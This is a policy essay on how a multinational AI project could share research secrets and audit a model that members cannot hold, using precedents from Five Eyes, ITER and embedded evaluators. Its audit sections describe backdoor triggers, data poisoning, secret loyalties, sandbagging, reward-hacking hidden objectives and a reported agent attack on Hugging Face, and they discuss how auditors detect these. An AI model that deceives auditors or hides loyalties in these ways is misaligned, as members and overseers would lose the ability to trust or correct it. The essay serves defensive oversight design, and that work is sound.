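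Two analysts, Sidharth Kaushal and Sophia Gaston, told members of the British parliament in 2025 that it was too early to admit countries such as Japan and South Korea to AUKUS. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) quotes Gaston's view that the pact must first work among "the three most compatible, integrated and in-sync countries". Kaushal saw unresolved differences in how partners control information, particularly with Japan. Japan and South Korea are founders in MacAskill's plan, so his project would face this problem from the start.

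AUKUS also shows how the need to protect partners' confidentiality can stop a government from publishing. The committee wanted the government to publish a version of a British review of the pact. Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) reports that the minister Dan Jarvis replied in May 2026 that this would not be appropriate, because the government had to protect the confidentiality of American and Australian contributors, among others. Members of a joint AI project might find it equally hard to tell their parliaments what the money had bought.

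### Leaks of marked documents

Honest readers can learn the rule from a marking, and prosecutors can use the marking to help prove that a leaker knew the rule, but it can't stop someone who already has the document from sharing it. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence in a group on Discord, an online chat service. Some of the documents carried the NOFORN marking, and some members of the group lived abroad. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

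ODNI requires agencies' computer systems to keep out unauthorised people, and the markings are machine-readable so that software can apply them. These controls did not stop Teixeira, because his job gave him access to the network and he had a top-secret clearance. An agency can catch someone like him only if it notices that he is reading material unrelated to his work and acts on what it finds.

A partner's own staff can also leak material. Between 2007 and 2011 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Russia information from a network that the Five Eyes countries share. The markings did not stop him because Canada was entitled to the material. The other four countries relied on Canada to vet and supervise its own officers, and members of a joint project would rely on each other in the same way.

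### Trust, similar laws and an unequal partner

The partnership survived Delisle because its members had cooperated successfully for decades. Over that time, they have learned how well each partner protects secrets and how it responds to a failure. The four founding countries in MacAskill's plan that are outside the Five Eyes have their own intelligence ties with Washington, but they lack that shared history as a group.

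The system also depends on partners having similar laws. An American officer can release a report only if the recipient will protect it to "substantially the same degree". A government can promise that only if it vets staff in a comparable way and can prosecute leakers. The Five Eyes countries have related legal traditions and work in English, so they can more easily understand each other's markings and procedures.

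The third condition is less comfortable for a joint project. The five governments don't publish how much each contributes, but the United States spends far more on intelligence than the other four and is widely thought to produce most of the shared material. It can therefore set the terms, and its directive allows sharing only when the United States stands to benefit. The smaller partners accept this because they receive much more than they could collect alone.

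Washington can also tighten the terms without asking its partners. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, ordered agencies to treat all intelligence on the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine as NOFORN, which excluded the Five Eyes partners. *Has US shut its Five Eyes allies out of* (2025) traces this account to a CBS News report that cited anonymous officials. The order didn't clearly restrict diplomatic channels or battlefield intelligence for Ukraine, according to Particle.news' *Gabbard Bars Five Eyes From Ukraine Peace-Talk Intelligence With NOFORN Directive*. The United States had cut back New Zealand's access much more in the 1980s, in a dispute over nuclear ships.

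Such decisions can also hurt the larger partner. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warns that American disregard for allies' expectations of reciprocity could leave those allies less able to share information in return. That risk may restrain Washington in intelligence, where allies have their own sources. In a joint AI project, American companies would probably contribute most of the early research secrets, so the other members would have less to withhold.

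Under ODNI's criteria, intelligence produced jointly with another government can't go to a third country without that government's consent. In a joint AI project, such a rule would give smaller members a say over who sees findings that their own researchers helped produce. They would still have no right to see what an American team had found by itself, even if they had paid for the computers it used.

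## Dividing research findings into sharing levels

A joint AI project could divide its research findings into sharing levels by who produced them or by how much harm a leak would do. A Five Eyes partner's right to an intelligence report depends largely on who produced the report. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, also divides knowledge by origin.

### How ITER separates old knowledge from new

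ITER's members are the European Union's atomic energy community, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their 2006 agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) calls intellectual property "background" if a member already had it or develops it outside the project, and "generated" if it comes from the project's own work.

A member that produces a result must promptly tell the others and give them the details. It can own the result, but every other member gets a free, permanent licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner must offer the others licence terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else.

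Background knowledge stays with its owner. If the ITER reactor depends on it, the other members get a free research licence, unless it is a trade secret. In that case, the organisation that runs ITER may use it to build, operate and repair the reactor but must keep it confidential, and the other members get only a promise that the owner will do its best to sell them a licence or the finished part. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database in which members' agencies and contractors declare both kinds of knowledge.

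This split would suit the companies that a joint AI project needs most. They could let the custodian train the model with their secret methods without sharing those methods with every member. Smaller members would have a firm right to whatever the project discovered with their money.

The line between old and new would soon blur, though. If a company brought a secret data recipe and the project improved it, the other members would have a right to the improvement but couldn't use it without the original recipe.

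Where a finding came from is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. ITER can promise the "widest possible dissemination" of its results because a leak of reactor know-how would mostly cost its owner money. If a joint AI project discovered a cheap way to make models better at designing weapons, the same rule would require it to share the details with every member.

### What safety institutes would share and withhold

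*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by sensitivity. It covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, which can test models from the leading companies, should share with the newer institutes in an international network.

Thurnherr asks whether the information includes sensitive or proprietary research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institutes share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they withhold it from the network but might still give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are uncertain, they decide case by case.

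The default-sharing group contains software for testing models, standards for testing models and managing risks, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. Sharing these helps other countries do useful work and makes companies less likely to move to wherever the rules are weakest. The uncertain group contains early safety research, forecasts, detailed testing methods, and test results shared after a model's release.

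Thurnherr would withhold weights, secret algorithms, access to unreleased models, pre-release test results, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Incident reports could show thieves where a company is weak. Pre-release test results could point competitors towards promising research, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute that passed them on.

That last concern matters less in a joint project, because its members would own the model together and need its test results to decide whether to release it. The categories are also broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges, and the paper doesn't cover who makes each decision, how quickly, or how anyone could challenge it.

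### A marking procedure

A joint project should decide who may read a finding based on how sensitive it is, and whose consent is needed to share it further based on where it came from. Three levels would probably be enough: public, all members, and named readers. "All members" would mean cleared staff from every member government, and "named readers" would mean listed individuals who each need the finding for their work.

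The team that made the finding would propose a marking, and a disclosure officer employed by the project would confirm or change it. The officer shouldn't work for a member government or a contractor, because either might want to protect its own advantage. The officer would ask:

- How much would the finding help an outsider build a stronger model or cause harm?
- Which people need it to make the model safer or to repair it?
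- Could a shorter version give them what they need and leave out the dangerous part?

A reasonable deadline would be seven working days, the American agencies' usual limit for routine requests, with 24 hours for anything urgent. If the officer missed the deadline, a safety finding would go to all members automatically. A training method would go to an appeal panel instead, since the project couldn't take it back after releasing it.

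The researchers or any member could appeal a restriction to a panel of three people from different member countries, which would have ten working days to decide. Members can't challenge a restriction they don't know about, so the project would need a register of every restricted finding, with its date and the reason for the restriction. Titles in the register would have to be vague enough not to reveal which methods work.

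A similar arrangement already exists between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

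METR also states in its reports whether the redactions matter. It opens its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, by saying that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. A joint project could require such a statement on every shortened finding, so that readers know how far to rely on the finding.

An owner that does its own redacting will probably withhold too much. The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. Another source said that arguments and redactions arise because information that companies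 regard as crucial property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Every marking should expire on a set date or after a set event. The finding would then open to all members, but not to the public, unless the panel gave written reasons for an extension. The project should also record how often the panel overturns each officer's decisions, to identify anyone who withholds too much.

### Four findings put through the test

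| Finding | All members receive | Only named readers receive | Restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that halves training cost | The new budget for the next model | The method | After nine months, unless the panel extends it |
| A way to detect deception in a model | The method and how often it fails | The custodian's own test cases and alarm settings | When the custodian replaces them |
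| A biological-risk test result | The conclusion, the score and an outline of the tests | Transcripts and the techniques that drew out dangerous answers | No fixed date; review every two years |
| An unfixed weakness in the safeguards | A warning about which uses to suspend | How to exploit it | When every site has installed the fix |

The cheaper training method fails both of Thurnherr's questions. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, outsiders would need about four to eight months to match a halving of training cost, so nine months of secrecy would usually be enough. Members would still benefit because the next model would be cheaper or better. Members with AI companies would want the method itself, but they would have to accept the delay when they joined.

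A deception detector might look inside the model for signs that it is stating something it has reason to treat as false. A good detector benefits every member that relies on the model and does little to make a model more capable. The details of the custodian's version need more protection, because someone who knew them could train a model to avoid triggering it. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly argues that attackers who don't know how the filters for harmful training data work will find it harder to produce poisoned data that gets through.

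Suppose that in the biological test the model helped testers plan part of the production of a dangerous virus. Every member would need to know that before agreeing to a release, but few people would need the transcripts. Thurnherr warns that even a risk estimate could encourage a malicious person to seek access to the model, so the score shouldn't go to the public until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic also restricts outside reviewers in this field. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

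The unfixed weakness is the most urgent of the four. Engineers at every site should get the details within 24 hours, and members should get a warning they can act on, such as an instruction to suspend use by outside contractors. If the project waited for the routine seven days, members would keep using a model whose safeguards a hostile user could already defeat.

### When a safety finding also raises capability

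Some findings belong in two rows of the table. Thurnherr notes that research into making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and therefore more useful. For example, a technique that taught a model to notice its own mistakes would prevent accidents but also let the model finish longer and harder tasks, including hacking.

The officer could start by estimating how much extra computing would give the same gain in ability. If the technique cut training cost by 10%, outsiders whose training efficiency triples each year would match that gain in about five weeks. The project should share it with all members, because safer models are worth giving up a five-week lead. If the technique halved training cost, sharing it would give up a lead of several months.

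A shortened version may solve the problem. If it doesn't, the project could give the technique to named safety staff at each member and keep it from teams that build competing models. Sharing with outsiders is harder to justify, but the case for it gets stronger as they approach the same abilities. The finding does little to speed up a rival that is already about to build a dangerous model, and everyone benefits if it makes that model safer.

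A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate safety information from trade secrets. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which people can check for signs of bad behaviour. Some AI company staff discussed new designs that would write out fewer of these steps. These designs are trade secrets, but they are also the reason for the safety concern.

In September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had warned internally about designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

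One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that OpenAI allowed him to discuss a proposal with an outside researcher, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Under the procedure above, a written marking on that version would have made clear what he could send, but a reviewer would still have needed to see the underlying design to judge whether it was safe. Even METR can't see model architecture at Anthropic. The joint project's appeal panel should be able to see everything, including designs.

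### What compartments cost in speed

The best-known argument about compartmentalizing research took place in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its head, General Leslie Groves, told workers only what they needed to know, according to the Nuclear Museum. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted his scientists to talk freely with one another and in return accepted tight controls on contact with the outside.

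The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the resulting rules. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily. A group leader could give someone access to a particular item, and a division leader could grant a cleared person general access with a written recommendation. Groves complained that the weekly colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians couldn't. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

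The laboratory finished its work in about two years, so open discussion didn't prevent success. Nobody can say how much longer the bomb would have taken under Groves's original rules. Two of the laboratory's scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments would have limited what each could learn from colleagues, but each would still have known his own work.

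The evidence from AI companies is thinner. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, in 2025 OpenAI limited employees to projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting". Only people with access could discuss the model later released as o1 with the team building it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no figures. *AI Integrity* says many security measures impose significant "productivity taxes", also without measuring them, and calls the protection of algorithmic secrets underdeveloped.

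One documented delay occurred during an investigation of OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Secrecy can also discourage warnings. Tomek Korbak, another of the fired researchers, said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

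Even without good measurements, a project can estimate how many leaks compartments would have to prevent to be worth the delay they cause. A leaked method that halves training cost gives a rival at most four to eight months. If compartments slow research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, they would have to prevent at least one such leak every three to six years. If they slow it by 30%, they would have to prevent one every year or two.

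A defector who knows many methods could do much more damage than one who knows only one. Five methods that each halved the cost would together cut it 32-fold if their effects multiplied, though in practice some would overlap. The project should therefore let its scientists talk freely about most things and put only its few most valuable methods in separate compartments, with different people in each.

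### Foreign researchers and the limits of secrecy

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could keep secrets from the most capable states without harming its own research. They say that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them would send their skills abroad, and those who stayed might have to move to an isolated site. The paper therefore recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, but not a rival superpower.

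But the paper also gives a good reason for stricter rules. A researcher who visits family in a hostile country might be pressured to reveal research ideas before officials let them leave. This would work even on a loyal person, so a background check before hiring wouldn't remove the risk.

Most researchers don't need the most valuable secrets. If 50 people know the main training methods, the project can vet those 50 thoroughly, limit their travel and pay them well for the inconvenience, while everyone else works under ordinary company rules. *AI Security Priorities* supports vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Such vetting could judge individuals by their circumstances instead of excluding whole nationalities. A joint project would also treat citizens of all its member countries as insiders, so it could choose cleared staff from a larger pool than a purely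 American project could.

Los Alamos gives the reply some support. Groves dropped his plan to put the scientists in uniform because many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected, but they accepted fences, travel limits and, from late 1943, censorship of their letters. They were working during a world war, though, and today's AI researchers have well-paid alternatives.

The reply is weaker if the best researchers lack clearance. Shutting them out of the central methods would waste much of their talent, and some would leave for companies that trusted them. So the project should keep the restricted group small and review often whether its members still need to be in it. If the group grows to include most of the laboratory, the objection from Hendrycks and colleagues applies in full.

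### Staff exchanges as a sharing level

A staff exchange is a sharing level of its own, because a member that sends an engineer to work with the project's training team for a year receives most of what that team knows, however the documents are marked. The custodian can close an account or delete a file, but it can't remove what the engineer has learned. The treaty should therefore limit the number of exchange places and decide which teams they are in.

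Fuchs was one of nineteen scientists in the British mission at Los Alamos. In 1946 the United States passed a law that ended most nuclear sharing with other countries, including Britain. The British scientists had already gone home with what they had learned, and some of them helped Britain build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

Ownership rules don't keep research secrets from leaving with staff. Under ITER's agreement, the ITER Organization owns anything that seconded staff invent, but they still remember it after they leave. AI companies have the same worry about outside evaluators who work in their offices. The Indian Express reports that the companies have discussed having their own staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure wouldn't stop an evaluator from moving to a rival a month later.

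A joint project could add a waiting period for anyone who has worked on a restricted method. They would spend the next nine months, on full pay, away from any team that trains competing models. The method's restricted marking would last equally long, so the knowledge would be less valuable by the time they could use it elsewhere. However, members send people partly to learn, and some would see the delay as a reason not to send anyone.

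The project could more easily offer visitors places on its safety and testing teams, because they would mostly learn things that it wants every member to know and could use as soon as they got home. They would still hear about other work over lunch, so the project should choose them as carefully as it chooses its own staff.

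## Auditing a model whose weights the member does not hold

A government that relies on the model in its hospitals and power stations needs better evidence of how well it behaves than the fair idea an engineer gets from a year on the custodian's safety team. Because the member doesn't hold readable weights, the custodian could replace the model, weaken it or tamper with it without the member noticing. Members therefore need a right to audits by people who don't answer to the custodian.

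### Five questions and the access each one needs

A member without the weights will want to know whether the model is safe and whether it has hidden instructions or loyalties that favour one member. The member will also want to know whether the deployed model is the one the auditors examined, whether all members get the same model, and whether everyone uses it as agreed.

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Extra signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, make some comparisons much faster. White-box access lets auditors study the weights and the calculations that lead to an answer. They can do this on the custodian's own machines, so no copy of the weights has to leave the building. Training records show what went into the model, and auditors posted at the site can see how staff run it. Wider access also exposes more research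 secrets, so the project should match the access to the question the audit needs to answer.

| Question | Access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe? | Queries to a version without safeguards, plus the internals and permission to fine-tune a test copy | An ordinary account shows the refusals, not what the model could do without them |
| Does it hide instructions or loyalties? | Internals and training records | The behaviour may appear only after a signal the auditors don't know |
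| Is the model in service the one auditors examined? | A fingerprint of the weights checked on site, or reruns of sample answers on trusted machines | The custodian could show auditors one model and run another |
| Do all members get the same model? | Queries; output probabilities make the test faster | Queries are usually enough, because members can compare results |
| Does everyone use it as agreed? | Usage records and auditors posted at the data centre | The weights don't record who used them or for what |

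Nuclear regulators judge the safety of Urenco's plants with only a partial view of the centrifuges. But they are looking for accidents in machines that nobody designed to fool them, whereas auditors of an AI model have to consider that someone might have designed it to deceive them.

### How a hidden loyalty gets into a model

*AI Integrity*, the report on backdoors and secret loyalties, opens with an imagined case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with text that passes the filter. The resulting model writes good software, but adds subtle security flaws when there are signs that the code is American. The company finds out nine months later, when it can no longer tell which code is safe. In a joint project, a partner might be able to do the same without breaking in.

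The report distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. Ordinary tests of ability should reveal sabotage. The mildest form of subversion, political bias, is also fairly easy to find with queries alone, because it affects every answer on the subject. Members could write their own questions on sensitive topics, although they might disagree about which answers are neutral.

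A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a day would need 572 years to try them all. An attacker can also require two signals at once, such as a company's name and a certain style of code.

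A model with a secret loyalty would work towards the attacker's goals in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and would try to avoid detection. According to *AI Integrity*, current models aren't capable enough for this but may become so in the near future.

Planting a backdoor takes little data. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At 1,150 tokens each, that is 287,500 tokens. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or about 288 million tokens. That is still only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The largest model in the experiments was far smaller than a frontier model, so the number of documents needed to backdoor a joint project's model could be different.

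Insiders can tamper with a model more easily in the last stages of training, which mostly use private data that developers probably check less carefully. *AI Integrity* singles out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Members of a joint project would have similar reasons to worry about the custodian's leaders and the government that supplies most of its staff.

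Training records help auditors look for poisoned data, but they may not be enough. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI reviewer told exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poisoned examples. In another attack, the model generalised to a trigger and a harmful behaviour that were both absent from the training data.

*AI Integrity* suggests buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work, which members can do without audit rights. For example, a ministry could have an open-weight model review the code that the joint model writes, although a weaker model will miss some subtle flaws.

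### What auditors find with and without the internals

The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper argues that this white-box access lets auditors attack a model's safeguards more effectively, study how it reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Information about training and deployment would help them decide what to test. The paper also suggests that companies could allow all this without giving the weights away, by using special software interfaces, secure rooms and contracts.

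In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used to train chatbots. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scorer gave recipes with chocolate higher scores. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not find it.

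The sample was only four teams. The fourth lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. It still suggests that a member with only an ordinary account would probably miss a carefully hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues 2026), a larger test, gave more mixed results. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used another model to write many varied queries, which need only black-box access. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped. Some tools worked well alone but did little for the agent, so part of the difficulty may lie in how well the auditor uses them.

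Fine-tuning access matters when a model conceals its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues 2025), a study involving AISI, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Querying the models didn't expose the underperformers because they convincingly imitated weaker models. Training on a single correct answer restored their full performance, but sometimes improved the honest models too, which could raise false alarms.

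*AI Integrity* also cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, and it predicted almost perfectly when a planted backdoor was about to take effect, without anyone needing to know the trigger in advance. But the classifier only detects the behaviour when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching for backdoors before release. The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, and a state agency might choose a method that leaves a fainter signal.

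A joint project should still give auditors access to the model's internals. Auditors with this white-box access can also use every query-based tool, so they lose nothing if those tools turn out to work better. The risk is that an auditor leaks what they have seen.

### Checking that the model in service is the one auditors examined

A clean audit gives little assurance if the custodian then runs a different model. The simplest check uses a hash of the weights, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies the software on a sealed copy's server. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

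When the auditors finish their examination, the custodian would calculate the fingerprint in their presence and send it to every member. Later, an auditor at the data centre would recalculate it from the weights the servers are using. A machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second would need about nine minutes for a model of 1.05 terabytes. Publishing the fingerprint is safe because nobody can work out the weights from it.

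The project would need a separate fingerprint for each approved version, since compressing the weights or fine-tuning them for one member changes the fingerprint. *AI Integrity* warns that an attacker could also plant a trigger by swapping the model's standing instructions, the hidden text it reads before each question. The fingerprint should therefore also cover those instructions, the safeguards and the software.

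The weights change throughout training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare. Auditors would need saved copies to reconstruct what happened, and *AI Integrity* expects storage to become a major bottleneck. Saving a trillion-parameter model's weights after each of 100,000 training steps would take at least 100,000 terabytes.

A member that can't enter the data centre could ask for some of the answers it received to be rerun. A model chooses each word by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing a random number. Suppose it gives "valve" 60%, "pump" 30% and "pipe" 10%, and the random number is 0.72. Numbers below 0.60 select "valve" and numbers from 0.60 to 0.90 select "pump", so the model writes "pump". A weaker model that gave the same words 50%, 20% and 30% would write "pipe" with the same random number. If the custodian records the random numbers, anyone with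 the approved weights can rerun an answer and check whether the words match.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even a rerun of the same model will have a few mismatches. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) could still distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about 225 words.

If a fraction *f* of answers comes from the wrong model and the auditor reruns *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

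1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of answers are wrong, rerunning about 300 requests gives a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. If only 0.1% are wrong, it takes about 3,000 reruns, which is 0.3% of a day's answers for a member whose civil servants receive a million a day. The member must choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the custodian can't prepare for the check. The member also has to let someone else read the sampled requests, and the custodian has to supply any standing instructions that the member never saw.

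Whoever does the reruns has to hold the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes rerunning declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, but calls this "a tall order". A few servers controlled by the auditors inside the custodian's building would be easier to arrange and wouldn't create another site to protect. Attestation could also confirm which file a server loaded, unless someone had broken the chip's protection.

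### Checking that every member gets the same model

Members can test for equal treatment themselves. Two members ask the same set of questions with known answers and compare their scores. If the proper model gets a share *p* right and the weaker one a share *q*, the number of questions each member needs is roughly

*n* = 15.8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The figure 15.8 gives a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference.

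| Proper model's score | Score of the member with worse service | Questions each member asks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | About 600 |
| 80% | 75% | About 2,200 |
| 80% | 78% | About 13,000 |
| 80% | 79% | About 51,000 |

The last row could describe a custodian that sends one request in ten to a model that scores 70%. Cheating on a few requests is therefore much harder to detect than cheating on all of them, though a member with a million requests a day could still run the test. If nine members each tested once a month, they would get about one false alarm a year between them, so a bad result should lead to a second test before anyone makes an accusation.

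Comparing the wording of answers takes fewer queries than comparing scores. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a service and to a copy of the model it claimed to run, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With about ten answers to each prompt, the test typically caught 77% of the alterations they tried, such as compressing or fine-tuning the model. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released.

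Companies may alter a model to save money or add features, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. A joint project should require the custodian to announce such changes and apply them to everyone. Members should also hide their test questions among ordinary requests, because a custodian that recognised the questions could send them to a better model than members usually get. The questions need to be harmless too. Otherwise a safety filter might send them to a weaker model, as Anthropic's does with Fable 5, and members would mistake this for unequal service.

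### Checking what the host does with the model

Under remote access, the custodian can see how each member uses the model, but the members can't see how the custodian or its host government uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and inspectors confirm the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work. The centre then has to show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to do anything the agreement forbids.

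Accounting for chip-hours works better against a secret training run than against secret use of a model. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and inspectors can confirm how 97.5% of those hours were used. The remaining 6,000 chip-hours equal 250 chips running all day. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but enough to run 15 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each, which might be all a military planning staff needs.

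Inspectors could also try to infer what chips are doing from outside signs such as power consumption. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would probably be difficult when a state is trying to hide something, and interviews and whistleblower protection, which can expose many kinds of violation, are more promising. Secret use of the model would involve engineers, one of whom might report it if the treaty protected whistleblowers.

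### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same and give them "employee-level" access. Later that month GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper that Casper co-wrote, recommended that such assessments run continuously and produce detailed reports at least every quarter. It suggested starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

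Anthropic went first, admitting a METR team in October. Staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

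Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of posting examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its regulator, while Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Members of a joint project would be closer to the regulator's position if the treaty gave them the right to appoint auditors.

Deeper access can limit what an auditor is free to publish, as two METR publications from the same autumn show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions. Sixteen days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had seen sensitive internal data and interviewed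 researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but it would be a weak reason to keep them from governments that jointly owned the model, provided their staff had clearance.

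OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, and their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December to study how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will check, for example, the claims that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect a model that planned to do so.

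| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can study | Internal systems, about as much as the company's own risk staff | A few models, including at least one internal one, their written reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | Selected models and saved training stages, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
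| Main limits on access | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or property reasons |
| Main limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, no veto over risk findings | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Redactions; nothing learned only from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it |

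METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which makes tools for studying a model's internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

Critics point out that this isn't the access Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its terms aren't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would give an employee who knew of a hidden problem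 a good reason not to contact the team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

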